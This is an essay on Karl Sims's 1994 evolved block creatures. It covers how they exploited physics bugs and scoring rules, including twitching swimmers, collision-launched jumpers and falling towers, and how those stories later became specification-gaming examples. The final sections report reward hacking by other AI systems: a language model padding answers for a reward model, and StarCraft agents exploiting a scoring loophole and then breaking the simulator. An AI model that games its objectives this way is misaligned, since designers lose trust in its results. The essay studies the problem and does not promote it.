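An adaptive method keeps the estimated error of each step below a nonzero tolerance. It checks the accuracy of the motion, not whether energy stays constant. If the remaining errors are all in the same direction, they still add up, but far more slowly. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022), which describes a simulator for a tunnelling machine, compared several integration methods in the same jointed-body simulation. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta was accurate over short periods but accumulated energy drift over long ones. Sims's trials lasted only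 about ten seconds, which left little time for a slow drift to benefit a creature.

High-order methods also rely on smooth motion, and a block creature does not always move smoothly. A spring switches on when a joint reaches its limit, and a neuron that computes an "if" can reverse a muscle instantly. The usual error formulas do not hold at these moments. The program can take shorter steps around each abrupt change but cannot remove it.

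Some integrators avoid the steady drift. Teyssier describes symplectic Euler, a small change to Euler's method that updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. For the oscillator, this exactly preserves a quantity close to the true energy, so the computed energy fluctuates but does not climb. The simulator for the tunnelling machine uses this method, and its energy error settled within a narrow range. Teyssier's guarantee applies only when acceleration depends on position alone, so it would not have held in Sims's water, where drag depended on velocity.

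An integrator also cannot correct errors in the forces it receives. If a collision rule produces too large a push, a more accurate method will just compute the wrong motion more accurately. Similarly, smaller time steps would not have made the drag formula behave like real water. In Taylor and Massey's later version, some creatures still flew apart when large numerical errors accumulated.

### The swimmers that evolved

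Under the published system, the swimming runs produced many simple creatures that paddled or wagged a tail. Some runs also produced more complex swimmers. A few pulled themselves along with specialised sculling limbs, and others used a pair of symmetrical flippers or many similar ones.

Several long water snakes also evolved, which swam by bending in smooth waves. The drag formula suits this body well. As a wave travels towards the tail, the slanted sides of the blocks push both sideways and backward against the fluid. The sideways pushes largely cancel along the body, and the backward pushes drive the snake forward. The sides meet no resistance as they slide lengthwise, so a slender snake's length adds little drag.

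These were the forms Sims had hoped for, and the video narration on Complexity Explorer compares some of their strategies to those of real animals. Lehman and colleagues report that the locomotion that evolved after the patches did not violate the laws of physics. Sims published no swimming speeds or energy measurements, so readers can't tell from the papers how much a small leftover error may have helped any one swimmer.

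Creatures bred to follow a light in water had to steer as well as swim. Some evolved fins that turned them towards the light in response to their photosensors, while others changed the angle of their beating paddles. One in the video has propeller-like fins that tilt according to the light's direction, which lets it swim up or down very well. Another appears to flail at random but still reaches the light. Some followers failed to turn when the light was in certain positions.

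## Jumping: creatures launched by hitting themselves

The jumping runs restored gravity and the ground, and they exposed a fault in another part of the physics code. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. This triggered an error in collision detection and response that "popped them airborne like impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

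### Two ways to score a jump

Sims described two scores for jumping. One was the maximum height above the ground reached by the creature's lowest part during the trial, and the other was the average height of the lowest part over the trial.

Both scores measure the height of the creature's lowest part, so the entire creature has to leave the ground. A 4-metre tower that stands still scores zero. Peter Krčah later used a score that measured the height of the centre of gravity, which let static towers do well. A jumper could add a little to Sims's score by folding its legs, but only once it was in the air.

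The two scores favour different jumps. The table compares three invented creatures in a ten-second trial under Earth's gravity, assuming each keeps its shape in flight.

| Behaviour | Maximum height | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 1 metre | 1 m | 0.06 m |
| Non-stop hops of 1 metre | 1 m | 0.67 m |
| One launch to 10 metres | 10 m | 1.9 m |

When creatures are scored on maximum height, repeating a jump adds nothing to the score. When they are scored on average height, constant hopping scores eleven times as much as one hop, but a single enormous launch still scores higher, partly because the creature stays up longer. Neither score could have prevented the collision exploit, since a creature thrown into the air by a bug really is high above the ground.

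Ordinary jumps had a height limit that the exploit did not, and growing larger did not raise it. If every length in a creature doubles, its muscles can push four times as hard over twice the distance, so they supply eight times the energy. The creature also weighs eight times as much, so it jumps no higher. If Sims's strength limit applied directly to the twisting force at a joint, large creatures would jump lower than small ones. Walkers had been able to raise their scores by growing taller and falling over, but jumpers had no similarly easy method.

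A jumping run probably also began with many scores at or near zero, because a random creature that twitches on the floor never lifts its lowest part. One accidental launch would stand out in such a population, and a creature had to launch only once in ten seconds to set its maximum height.

### How the simulator handled contact

The program first had to detect which blocks were touching. A creature with 21 blocks has 210 possible pairs, and testing them all at every step would be slow. Sims therefore used a hierarchy of bounding boxes, each enclosing one or more blocks. The program tested a pair of blocks for overlap only if their bounding boxes intersected. On land it also tested for collisions with the ground.

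Blocks that share a joint overlap there as soon as one of them bends. Sims allowed this overlap but did not let one block rotate through the other. When it tested two connected blocks for collision, the program left out the half of the smaller block nearest the joint. Only the outer 20 centimetres of a 40-centimetre limb would count, so the limb could swing freely until that part hit the block it was attached to. A creature could therefore hit itself by swinging a limb into the block that carried it, as well as by knocking two separate limbs together.

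Once the program had found a contact, it used one of two rules to push the blocks apart:

- At high speeds it applied an impulse, an instantaneous change in momentum, like the blow between two billiard balls.
- At low speeds it applied a penalty spring, an imaginary spring that pushes harder the more the blocks overlap.

Each rule suits a different kind of contact. A spring stiff enough to stop a fast block would require very short time steps. A block resting on the floor needs steady support, which a series of separate impulses provides poorly. Using both rules let Sims give surfaces whatever bounciness and friction he wanted.

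Penalty springs can add energy if blocks overlap too far before the program detects the collision. A spring of stiffness *k*, compressed by a distance *d*, stores energy of ½*kd*², and in reality something has to do work to compress it. But a simulation moves in steps, so two blocks can be apart at one step and overlapping at the next, and the spring then appears already compressed. Blocks approaching each other at 30 centimetres per second could overlap by 1 centimetre after a step of 1/30 of a second, but by only 2 millimetres after a step of 1/150. The spring would store 25 times as much energy after the longer step.

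Sims's program limited this error by redoing the previous time step with a shorter length whenever a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance. The check for overlapping blocks in newly grown bodies probably helped too, since it kept creatures from starting a jump with blocks pressed into each other like a compressed spring.

Lehman and colleagues describe a later case in which overlaps grew too large. Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out with a force that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

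### Why hitting yourself should not lift you

As with the swimmers, forces between a creature's own blocks should cancel, and a collision between two of them is no exception.

Suppose a creature has a 3-kilogram body and a 1-kilogram paddle, both floating at rest without gravity. An effector pulls them together until the paddle is moving left at 3 metres per second and the body is moving right at 1. Their momenta (mass times velocity) are 3 units to the left and 3 to the right, so the total is zero. In a perfectly bouncy collision, the paddle receives an impulse of 6 units to the right and the body 6 to the left. The paddle rebounds to the right at 3 metres per second, the body rebounds to the left at 1, and the total momentum is still zero. The forces at the joint cancel in the same way.

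Now suppose a bug gives the paddle its full 6 units but the body only 2. In general, if the two opposite impulses are *J*₁ and *J*₂ and the masses are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the velocity of the centre of mass changes by

(*J*₁ − *J*₂) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Here the centre of mass moves at 4 ÷ 4, or 1 metre per second to the right, although nothing outside the creature has pushed it. If the same error pointed upward under Earth's gravity, it would raise the centre of mass by about 5 centimetres. An error five times as large would raise it by 1.3 metres, because height is proportional to the square of the speed.

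This kind of error would also work in mid-air. If each blow added 1 metre per second of upward speed, a creature that hit itself more than ten times a second would gain speed faster than gravity could remove it, and would keep climbing.

A creature on the ground could also take off if an error made the impulses too large but kept them equal. Suppose the program counts the collision above twice and applies 12 units to each block. The total momentum is still zero, but the paddle now rebounds at 9 metres per second and the body at 3. Their combined energy rises from 6 joules to 54. In mid-air this would only make the blocks fly apart faster. On the ground, a block thrown downward pushes against the floor, and the floor pushes the creature up. If all the energy went into height, 6 joules would lift this 4-kilogram creature 15 centimetres, and 54 joules would lift it 1.4 metres.

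### What might have gone wrong at the corners

Sims never published the exact fault. Both errors in the example are possible, and corners are an awkward case for either.

When a corner hits the middle of a flat face, the push is clearly at right angles to the face. When two corners meet, three faces come together on each block, and none is the obvious one to use. A tiny change in position can make the program switch from one face to another. If the program chose a direction separately for each block, the two pushes might not be opposite, leaving a net force that would move the whole creature. Alternatively, the program might find a corner of each block inside the other and treat one collision as two.

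These are guesses about code that nobody outside the project has described. Sims's papers probably give the rules he used after the repair, so they do not show which guess is right. His web page for the 1994 video links to a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes of unexpected cheating. Footage of a launch could show which blocks touched, but would not by itself reveal the faulty calculation.

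### Paddles and clacking parts

Two older accounts describe creatures that moved by hitting themselves, though neither mentions jumping or corners. In a mailing-list message titled *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, Witham (1997) recalled a bug in the physics that let creatures "gain momentum by clacking two parts together". He said Sims discovered the bug because creatures evolved to exploit it. Witham gave no source and did not link the bug to a particular task, although he listed getting high off the ground among the things Sims selected for.

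Hayles says the creatures that hit themselves with paddles exploited a bug in how the simulated physics defined conservation of momentum. She cites no source for this in her notes. She then quotes Sims's warning, in his SIGGRAPH paper, about energy leaks, but that paper describes no creature that hit itself.

She may have heard the story from Nicholas Gessler, who curated an exhibition of artificial-life art at UCLA. In her first note she thanks him for showing her Sims's videotape and says that many of the essay's ideas came from their conversations over several years. In another note she credits him with pointing out a different behaviour, that of a competitor that checked the cube's position only once.

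Hayles and Witham could be describing the same bug as Lehman and colleagues. In all three accounts, a creature moves by striking one part of its body with another, and a mistake in collision response is an obvious possible cause. The bug could be the same even though the tasks differed, because the same collision code presumably served every run. Creatures scored on height would have used the fault to go up, and creatures scored on speed would have used it to go sideways. A paddle is also a block with corners, so it could have triggered the same fault.

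However, the details do not match exactly. Lehman and colleagues describe a sudden launch that happened only when corners met in a certain way. Hayles describes an appendage that had evolved to deliver repeated blows, which suggests that the fault was easier to trigger. Sims might have fixed one collision bug and then encountered another.

The word "momentum" is consistent with either explanation. In its strict sense, it implies impulses that failed to cancel. But people also say that something "gains momentum" when they mean only that it speeds up, and impulses that were equal but too large could have sped up a creature on land. All three accounts most likely describe one fault, or closely related faults in the same collision code. Witham and Hayles may have heard the same story, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

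### The repair and the later jumpers

Lehman and colleagues report that the exploit stopped after a patch, but they do not describe the patch. Sims may have corrected how the program calculated impulses, tightened the limit on overlap or changed how it tested corners. Some of the published collision rules, such as the shortened time steps, would help with some of these faults, but he did not say when he added any of them. For the swimmers, the papers name a better integrator than the one that caused the trouble, but no such comparison is possible for the jumpers because there is no published description of the earlier collision code.

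The repaired system produced several simple jumping creatures. Sims wrote that jumping seemed to yield fewer strategies than swimming or walking, but he gave no reason. One likely reason is that a jump needs only a brief, strong push against the ground, while a creature can travel by paddling, wriggling, rocking, crawling or rowing. If he scored creatures by maximum height, they also had nothing to gain from landing well or jumping again.

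Some of Sims's walkers evolved to hop without any reward for height, so leaving the ground was not especially hard to evolve. Sims published pictures of the successful jumpers and included a jumping section in the video, but gave no jump heights for them or for the creatures that had launched themselves by mistake.

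## The cube contest: scoring, starting positions and strategies

The walkers, swimmers and jumpers were each tested alone. In Sims's second 1994 paper, two creatures compete for one cube, so a creature's score depends on its opponent as well as on its own movements. A behaviour that wins in one generation may lose in the next because the opponents have changed. The contest also gave tall creatures a new reason to fall over, because they could reach the cube that way.

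### Rules and sensors

The cube sat on flat ground at the centre of the arena, with one creature on each side. Sims turned the second creature by 180 degrees so that the cube lay in the same direction relative to a creature's body, whichever side it started from. The program switched on both controllers and simulated the two bodies, the cube and the ground for eight seconds. If neither creature moved for a full second, the program stopped the contest early and scored them where they were.

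Besides joint-angle and contact sensors, the competitors had photosensors for two colours of light. One colour came from a light in the cube and the other from a light at the opponent's centre of mass, so a controller could respond to each separately. Because Sims did not simulate shadows, a creature could sense the cube even with its opponent in the way.

The photosensors gave the direction of a light but not its distance, and the contact sensors responded to the cube as they did to any other surface. A creature therefore had no direct signal that it had reached the cube.

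### The score

At the end of the contest, the program found the shortest distance from any point on each creature's surface to the centre of the cube. If these distances are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first creature's score is:

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) ÷ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

Swapping the two distances gives the second creature's score. Each score ranges from 0 to 2, and the two scores always add up to 2, so each creature scores 1 in a tie.

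If the cube is 1 metre wide, a creature touching the middle of one face is 0.5 metres from the cube's centre. If its opponent is 1.5 metres from the centre, the difference between their distances is 1 and the sum is 2, so the first creature scores 1.5 and its opponent scores 0.5.

If the first creature then pushes its opponent 3 metres further away and keeps its own place at the cube, the opponent's distance becomes 4.5 metres. The difference is now 4 and the sum is 5, so the scores become 1.8 and 0.2. The first creature is no closer to the cube, but its score has risen by a fifth, and it would leave about a fifth more offspring.

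It could not have gained as much by moving closer. To score 1.8 with the opponent still at 1.5 metres, it would need a distance of 0.17 metres, which is inside the cube. Once a creature is touching the cube, nearly all the remaining gain comes from increasing the opponent's distance. Carrying the cube 3 metres away works as well as shoving the opponent 3 metres back, but another 3 metres would add only 0.075 to the score.

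The program measured a creature's distance to the cube from the nearest point of any of its blocks, so touching the cube with one outstretched arm counted as much as pressing the whole body against it. This affected the kinds of body that evolved. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon measured from the centre of each creature's root block instead, so reaching out with an arm would not by itself have improved a score.

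Sims added a bonus for surrounding the cube to settle contests that ended with both creatures touching it. If a creature touched the cube on the side opposite its own centre of mass, the program reduced its distance value. Sims did not publish the size of the reduction. Suppose two creatures are both 0.5 metres from the cube's centre and would otherwise tie. If one has an arm hooked around the far side and the program takes 0.2 metres off its distance, it scores 1.25 and the other scores 0.75.

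Only the final positions counted toward the score, so a creature that held the cube for seven seconds and lost it in the eighth got no credit for having held it.

### Falling onto the cube

A tall creature standing near the cube could topple onto it in a couple of seconds, before most crawlers arrived, and its body would then be in their way. Sims called this an "inelegant strategy" and took two measures against it.

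The first was to let each creature settle under gravity before the contest, much as the walkers did. A rigid column balanced on a flat base might stay upright through this too.

The second measure dealt with creatures that were still tall. On each side of the cube, Sims placed an imaginary plane that sloped upward from the ground, away from the cube. The program wedged each relaxed creature under the plane until it touched both the plane and the ground, so taller creatures had to start further from the cube.

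How well this worked depends on the slope. Let *a* be the distance from the cube's centre to the lower edge of the plane, *θ* the angle of the plane above the ground, and *h* the height of a thin, rigid tower. The tower's top touches the plane when the tower stands at a distance of *a* + *h*/tan *θ* from the centre. If its foot stays in place and it falls straight towards the cube, its top lands *h* closer, at a distance of:

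*a* + *h*/tan *θ* − *h*

At 45 degrees, tan *θ* is 1, so the height cancels out and the top always lands at distance *a*. As long as the plane's lower edge is clear of the cube, a tower of any height falls short and ends up no closer than a flat creature that never moved.

On a steeper slope, extra height extends the tower's reach by more than it moves the tower back, so a tall enough tower can hit the cube. The table uses invented figures, with a cube 1 metre wide and a plane whose lower edge is 2 metres from the cube's centre.

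| Slope of the plane | Starting distance of a 4-metre tower | Where its top lands | Shortest tower that can reach the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.9 m | 4.9 m from the centre | None |
| 45° | 6 m | 2 m from the centre | None |
| 60° | 4.3 m | On the cube | 3.55 m |
| 75° | 3.1 m | On the cube | 2.05 m |

Sims's paper does not give the plane's angle. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon set the plane at 45 degrees in their version of the contest and attributed this to Sims. They may have taken the angle from his drawing of the arena. If they were right, he chose the steepest slope that stops a rigid tower of any height.

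Hayles writes that exceptionally tall creatures evolved and controlled the cube by falling on it, and that Sims responded with a formula based on height. The sloping plane does amount to a formula for a thin tower, since the starting distance is *a* + *h*/tan *θ*. But Sims does not report in his paper that such creatures evolved, only that the starting zones help prevent the strategy. He may have anticipated it after his experience with the walkers.

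Even a 45-degree plane would not have stopped every creature from reaching the cube by falling forward. The plane penalised height, but a creature could carry extra length without being taller. For example, a 2-metre arm hanging from the top of the 4-metre tower in the table would not change where the tower starts, but it could cover the last 2 metres to the cube if it swung forward during the fall.

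Folding works even better. For example, four plates, each 1 metre long and 10 centimetres thick, could be hinged end to end and folded into a stack 40 centimetres high. Under a 45-degree plane, the front of the stack starts 2.4 metres from the cube's centre. The upper three plates could unfold up to 3 metres towards the cube, enough to reach it. Relaxing the body first may even have helped such creatures, because a long, floppy body could collapse into a low heap before the program set its starting distance.

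Some of Sims's creatures reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. The video narrator, in the transcript on Complexity Explorer, mentions others that "simply unfolded onto the cube". Sims listed falling forward among the ways of reaching the cube and did not treat it as a failure. He objected to strategies that used only potential energy, and a creature that extends an arm as it falls is also using its effectors.

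### Choosing the opponents

A swimmer needed one test per generation. For the contest, Sims compared several schemes for deciding which creatures would compete against each other. The table shows how many contests each scheme requires for a single population of 300.

| Scheme | Contests per generation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every creature against every other | 44,850 | Far too slow |
| Each creature against one random opponent | 150 | A weak creature can draw a weaker opponent and score well |
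| Knockout tournament | 299 | The first-round draw is still a matter of luck |
| Every creature against the previous generation's best | 299 | The champion's strategy can change suddenly |

Matching every creature against every other would take 150 times as many contests as matching each one against the champion, so a four-hour run would take about 25 days. Sims also considered giving each creature several random opponents, which would reduce the role of luck but require more contests.

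Sims could also divide the population into two species, with creatures breeding only within their own species and competing only against the other. He kept the size of each species constant, so neither could die out. A knockout tournament is hard to use with this arrangement because it would have to match members of the same species.

Sims had no overall measure of success for comparing the schemes, so he judged the results by eye. He found them most interesting when every creature faced the best opponent from the previous generation. One-species and two-species runs both produced intriguing strategies, but two species tended to interact in more interesting ways. Most of his published results come from two-species runs.

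Miconi and Channon explain why a losing species could keep improving under this scheme. Suppose the opposing champion always ends up 0.5 metres from the cube's centre. One challenger finishes 3 metres away and scores 0.29, while another finishes 2 metres away and scores 0.4. Both lose, but if both survive, the second leaves 40% more offspring. If only wins and losses counted, the two would score the same. The comparison is fair because both faced the same champion.

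The weakness of the scheme is that a whole species adapts to a single opponent. Miconi and Channon found in their own runs that a simple creature could become champion by luck or by exploiting one flaw in the current opposing champion. The other species then had to adapt to this new champion, even if it generally performed poorly. Sims had noticed that the best strategy could change suddenly between generations and mentioned the resulting instability as a drawback.

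### Fitness histories

Sims plotted the scores of the best creature in each species over 100 generations for four separate runs. Some species took many generations to reach the cube, while others found a fairly successful strategy within 10 or 20. In one of the four runs, one species succeeded early and the other never found an effective counter-strategy. The other three showed more interaction between the species. Across all his runs, the lead sometimes changed hands many times, and sometimes one species stayed ahead apart from temporary challenges.

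These curves show which species was ahead, but they are poor evidence that either was improving. Cartlidge and Bullock argue in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004) that plots of this kind are "effectively meaningless" as a measure of progress, because the opponents change from one generation to the next. A species that scores 1.0 for 50 generations might not have improved at all, or it might have improved a lot against rivals that improved just as fast.

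They demonstrated the problem by evolving two populations of 20 players to play rock-paper-scissors. When one population favoured rock, the other evolved towards paper, so the first then did better with scissors. In one version, the populations went through a full cycle in about 40 generations. Each kept adapting to its current opponents, but neither became better overall. A similar cycle in the cube contest could produce the lead changes that Sims reported.

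The run in which one species never caught up looks like what Cartlidge and Bullock call disengagement, where one population gets so far ahead that selection can no longer distinguish between members of the other. Sims's graded score should have made this less likely, for the reason Miconi and Channon give. But it would not have helped much if the champion shoved every challenger away, because their final distances would then have depended mostly on the shove. The plot alone cannot show whether the losing species had stopped improving or was improving too slowly to matter.

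A better test is to hold contests between champions from different generations. If the champion of generation 100 beats the opponents of generations 20, 40 and 60, its species has probably kept what it gained. Sims published no such tests. He did match the best creatures from many runs against each other. This tested them on unfamiliar opponents but could not show whether a run's later generations were better than its earlier ones.

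Researchers now have better ways to prevent cycling. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports that competing robots in early experiments improved at first, then began to abandon and rediscover the same strategies. It compares four methods on a predator-and-prey task: three keep an archive of past opponents, and the fourth tests new variants against opponents they have not trained against. All four produced lasting overall progress, although at very different rates. Sims's scheme kept only the latest champion as an opponent, so a species could lose its defence against an old strategy with no effect on its score until that strategy returned.

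### Strategies and counter-strategies

Some creatures stretched out arms to reach the cube, and others crawled to it like inchworms or rolled. A few walked on leg-like limbs.

Sims published the genotype and controller of one creature that rolled. It had three parts, a body and two arm-like appendages that grew from the same genetic description. Contact sensors and photosensors supplied signals to its neurons, which multiplied their inputs or compared a sum with a threshold. The diagram contains no oscillator, so the rhythm of the tumbling presumably came from sensor readings that changed as the creature rolled.

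The contests became more interesting when both species could reach the cube. In one sequence described in Complexity Explorer's transcript, a creature first evolved to tumble towards the cube, an opponent then evolved to block its path, and later a creature evolved to climb over the obstacle.

Sims saw two kinds of counter-strategy. Some exploited a specific weakness that the opposing species could fix with a minor change within a few generations. Others permanently defeated the original strategy, so the opposing species needed a new strategy to regain the lead.

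Many of the published competitors used the part of the score that depended on the opponent's distance. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. Another pushed its opponent away. An arm-like creature jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube, so it could gain from both the jab and the bonus for surrounding the cube. A two-armed creature covered the cube so that its opponent could not reach it.

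Other creatures moved the cube. The most successful strategy among the published group was to bat it sideways with one arm and catch it with the other, which moved it away from where an opponent was likely to be heading but kept it within the creature's own reach. Sims pictured three creatures that did this. The video narrator compares creatures that take the cube away to hockey players, and one contest in the video is between two such creatures.

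One large creature could walk away, taking the cube with it, and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster opponents. A crab-like creature walked well but often continued past the cube and over its opponent. Because the program measured only the final positions, it could lose the advantage it had gained by reaching the cube.

One of the two-armed creatures, which could whisk the cube aside very quickly, narrowly won the matches between the best creatures from different runs. The runner-up was a single arm that pushed the cube aside and then used its photosensors to follow it. If an opponent moved the cube in another direction, the arm groped towards the new position. At the end of the video, an arm that seeks the cube faces a creature that swipes the cube from the side, and the cube ends up just out of the arm's reach.

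### Why few creatures responded to their opponents

The light-following arm was unusual. Sims found that most creatures behaved much the same way whatever their opponent did, and only a few could reach for the cube wherever it went. He suggested that it may have been easier for a species to adapt over generations than for evolution to produce individuals that could adapt during a contest.

The rules probably contributed to this. The cube always started in the same direction from the creature's body, so a creature could find it without using its photosensors. In each generation, every member of a species faced the same champion. If that champion always knocked the cube to the left, a creature that always reached left could use a simpler controller and score as well as one that sensed where the cube had gone. When the champion's habit changed, selection could favour mutants that reached the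 other way.

Sims proposed running the contest with many species, so that a creature would have to beat a wider range of strategies to succeed. His matches between creatures from different runs slightly support this idea. The opponents in those matches varied, and the arm that could follow the cube came very close to winning.

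## How the exploits were recorded and retold

When Sims published the project in 1994, he described only one exploit, falling over, which both walkers and competitors in the cube contest used. A full account of the twitching swimmers and the self-launching jumpers first appeared in 2018. In the meantime, two other writers recorded versions of the story about creatures that hit themselves.

| Year | Source | Falling over | Twitching in water | Hitting themselves |
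|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Sims's two papers | A known risk, with remedies | General warning about bugs | General warning about bugs |
| 1997 | Witham | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two parts "clacking" together, task unstated |
| 1999 | Hayles | Onto the cube | Not mentioned | Paddles, task unstated |
| 2018 | Lehman and colleagues | Tall, rigid walkers | Errors from Euler's method | Corners touching, in jumping runs |

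The evidence is strongest for the falling creatures and weakest for the twitching swimmers, which rest on the 2018 account alone.

### Sims's warning

In 1994, Sims wrote that it "can be necessary" to prevent walkers from falling over, and he described a settling phase for doing so. He did not explicitly say that his own walkers had fallen over, but the remedy is so specific that he had almost certainly encountered the problem already.

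Sims warned that any bug in the physics simulation that leaked energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited", but he gave no example. In the SIGGRAPH paper he added that letting evolution find such bugs could be a "lazy and often amusing approach" to debugging a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. The word "often" suggests he had seen this happen several times.

Sims also had a reason to leave out the details, since the paper, as he told his readers, was not mainly about physical simulation, and he only summarised that part. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers more widely tend to report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others. A bug they have already fixed has no obvious place in such a paper.

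Langdon later quoted Sims's warning in an online bibliography of genetic programming, the breeding of computer programs, but cut the words about energy leaks and rounding errors. Without them, the warning implies that evolution will exploit any simulation bug. Sims's original claim was narrower and easier to defend, because a bug that supplies free energy can help almost any creature that has to move, while one that slows every creature down gives selection nothing to favour.

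### The bloopers video

Sims's web page links to "Virtual Creature Bloopers," which show some of the exploits. He does not date the bloopers or list the exploits in them. The footage probably comes from the original project, because it must have been recorded before the bugs were fixed, but he may have edited the clips together later.

Sims also points to "Life's Big Questions", a 1994 episode of the American television series *Scientific American Frontiers*. It has additional footage, and its presenter, Alan Alda, discusses the project. Sims's description of the episode does not mention any exploits.

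Lehman and colleagues published pictures of a toppling creature, with a link to a video, but no pictures of a twitching swimmer or an airborne jumper. Even without the code, labelled footage of those two would let a viewer count frames to estimate how many body lengths the swimmer covered per second or how long the jumper stayed in the air.

### How the 2018 collection was made

The collection's organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and produced from them a "greatest hits" of 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper. The preprint came out in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the paper in 2020.

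Sims co-authored the collection, so its account of his creatures has the backing of the person who built them. The account probably depends on him alone, since none of the people he thanked in 1994 for help with the software or the dynamics simulation (Gary Oberbrunner, Matt Fitzgibbon, Bruce Blumberg and Peter Schröder) is an author of the collection. The account appeared about 24 years after the events.

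Lehman and colleagues call their collection "fact-checked", and they aimed to confirm the stories with the original scientists. They do not describe checking them against old code or experimental records. Some details can be compared with the 1994 papers, though, and these agree. Both accounts describe trials of about ten seconds, ground with friction, and time for a creature to settle before scoring. The published integrator also fits the later account of the swimmers.

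The collection's 32 anecdotes show that such exploits happen in many different systems, but not what share of experiments they affect. The organisers wanted surprising stories, and researchers who had none had little reason to reply. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories into four rough groups. Sims's exploits fall into two of them, solutions that met the stated goal in an unintended way and solutions that took advantage of bugs in the simulation. The other two groups contain solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations and solutions that resembled those found in nature.

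Lehman and colleagues connect misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, where researchers worry that a sensible-looking reward may encourage perverse behaviour. For simulator bugs, they advise researchers to watch their evolved solutions on screen regularly to see whether they are reasonable.

### What is still missing

None of these accounts gives the number of runs in which an exploit appeared or the number of generations it took to evolve. They also omit the speeds of the falling or twitching creatures and the heights of the launched jumpers. We therefore can't tell whether the swimming bug spoiled most early runs or only a few memorable ones.

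The order of the repairs is also unknown. Lehman and colleagues discuss the walkers first and introduce the swimmers as part of "further" experiments. This may reflect the order in which Sims worked or the way they grouped the anecdotes. In his SIGGRAPH paper, Sims discussed swimming first.

The original code could settle some of these questions, but Sims appears never to have released it. His project page links to the papers and videos but not to any program, and he did not offer the code in the papers. People who rebuilt the system had to work from his published description. In 2001 Taylor and Massey found it remarkable that so little work had been published on replicating and extending his results.

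Even a public release of the program might not reveal the faults, because the final version would presumably include Sims's repairs. Anyone looking for the collision bug would need an older copy.

### From anecdotes to examples of reward hacking

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, helped bring the stories to a wider audience. By November 2018 Krakovna had compiled a public list of specification gaming examples, partly from the Lehman collection. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended.

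Krakovna's list has separate entries for Sims's falling, twitching and self-hitting creatures. All three fit the definition of specification gaming, which applies whether the fault was in the scoring or the simulator.

The list cites Sims's SIGGRAPH paper as the original source for all three entries and Lehman and colleagues as the source where Krakovna found them. For two of the entries, it also credits Janelle Shane, who writes a popular blog about AI mishaps. The 1994 paper is a reasonable citation for the experiment itself, but it doesn't describe the twitching or self-hitting creatures and gives only the general warning.

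Recent writers on reward hacking cite the list as general evidence that the problem is real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a widely used catalogue of dozens of real cases. The book's own, more modern examples include a drone that hovers near users to earn a coverage reward while dangerously draining its battery, and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by AI systems that write code, cites both the list and the DeepMind post.

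*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites Krakovna's work, but it reserves the term "reward hacking" for exploits that models learn during training, and studies how finished models exploit flaws in the tasks people give them. Sims's exploits are closer to the training stage, because they developed through selection over many generations. A creature's genotype did not change during its trial, and the creature had no information about the scoring formula.

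Sims's cases are good evidence that reward hacking does not require language, planning or understanding of the task, because block creatures with small controllers did it in 1994. They are much weaker evidence about how often modern systems will do it. The published accounts give no frequencies even for Sims's own runs, and a language model can find exploits in ways his creatures could not, such as reading the code that scores it.

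*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 sequel to the Lehman collection, documents its sources more clearly. It gives a source for each of its 26 anecdotes, 16 of which are new first-hand accounts, and puts the researchers' own words in block quotations. In the 2018 account of Sims's work, a reader cannot tell which phrases are his. For example, the comparison of the jumpers to grasshoppers may be his joke or someone else's.

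One case in the sequel closely resembles Sims's experience. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents to fight in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, so instead of killing them, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers closed this scoring loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

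### Details that changed along the way

Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) accurately describes, in one sentence, how a program meant to produce fast creatures produced tall ones that gained speed by falling over. It leaves out Sims's name, the date and his remedy.

Another story from the Lehman collection changed more as it passed through the same sources. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated agents that had to learn which objects were safe to eat and which, such as a mushroom, were poisonous. The agents ignored the objects and exploited the fact that food and poison always alternated. In Krakovna's list, this became a task of classifying mushrooms from images. Hackaday's version still included the alternation, but described the experiment as a practical AI tool for identifying toxic mushrooms that proved unreliable in the real world.

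Krakovna's entry for Sims's self-hitting creatures also leaves out some details. It describes the creatures clapping body parts together to get "free energy" from a collision bug, but does not mention that two corners had to meet or that the bug threw creatures into the air. Lehman and colleagues had used the phrase "free energy" for the swimmers.

Hayles correctly explains that taller competitors in the cube contest had to start further back, but later in the same essay she writes that Sims "put a limit on how tall the creatures can get". His papers mention no height limit. He did cap the number of blocks and keep mutated values within legal bounds, but he presented neither measure as a way to stop creatures from falling. The starting rule let the tallest bodies compete from further back, whereas a height limit would have eliminated them. Either rule would equally support Hayles's argument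 that a designer steps in when the simulated environment does not supply the right constraints.

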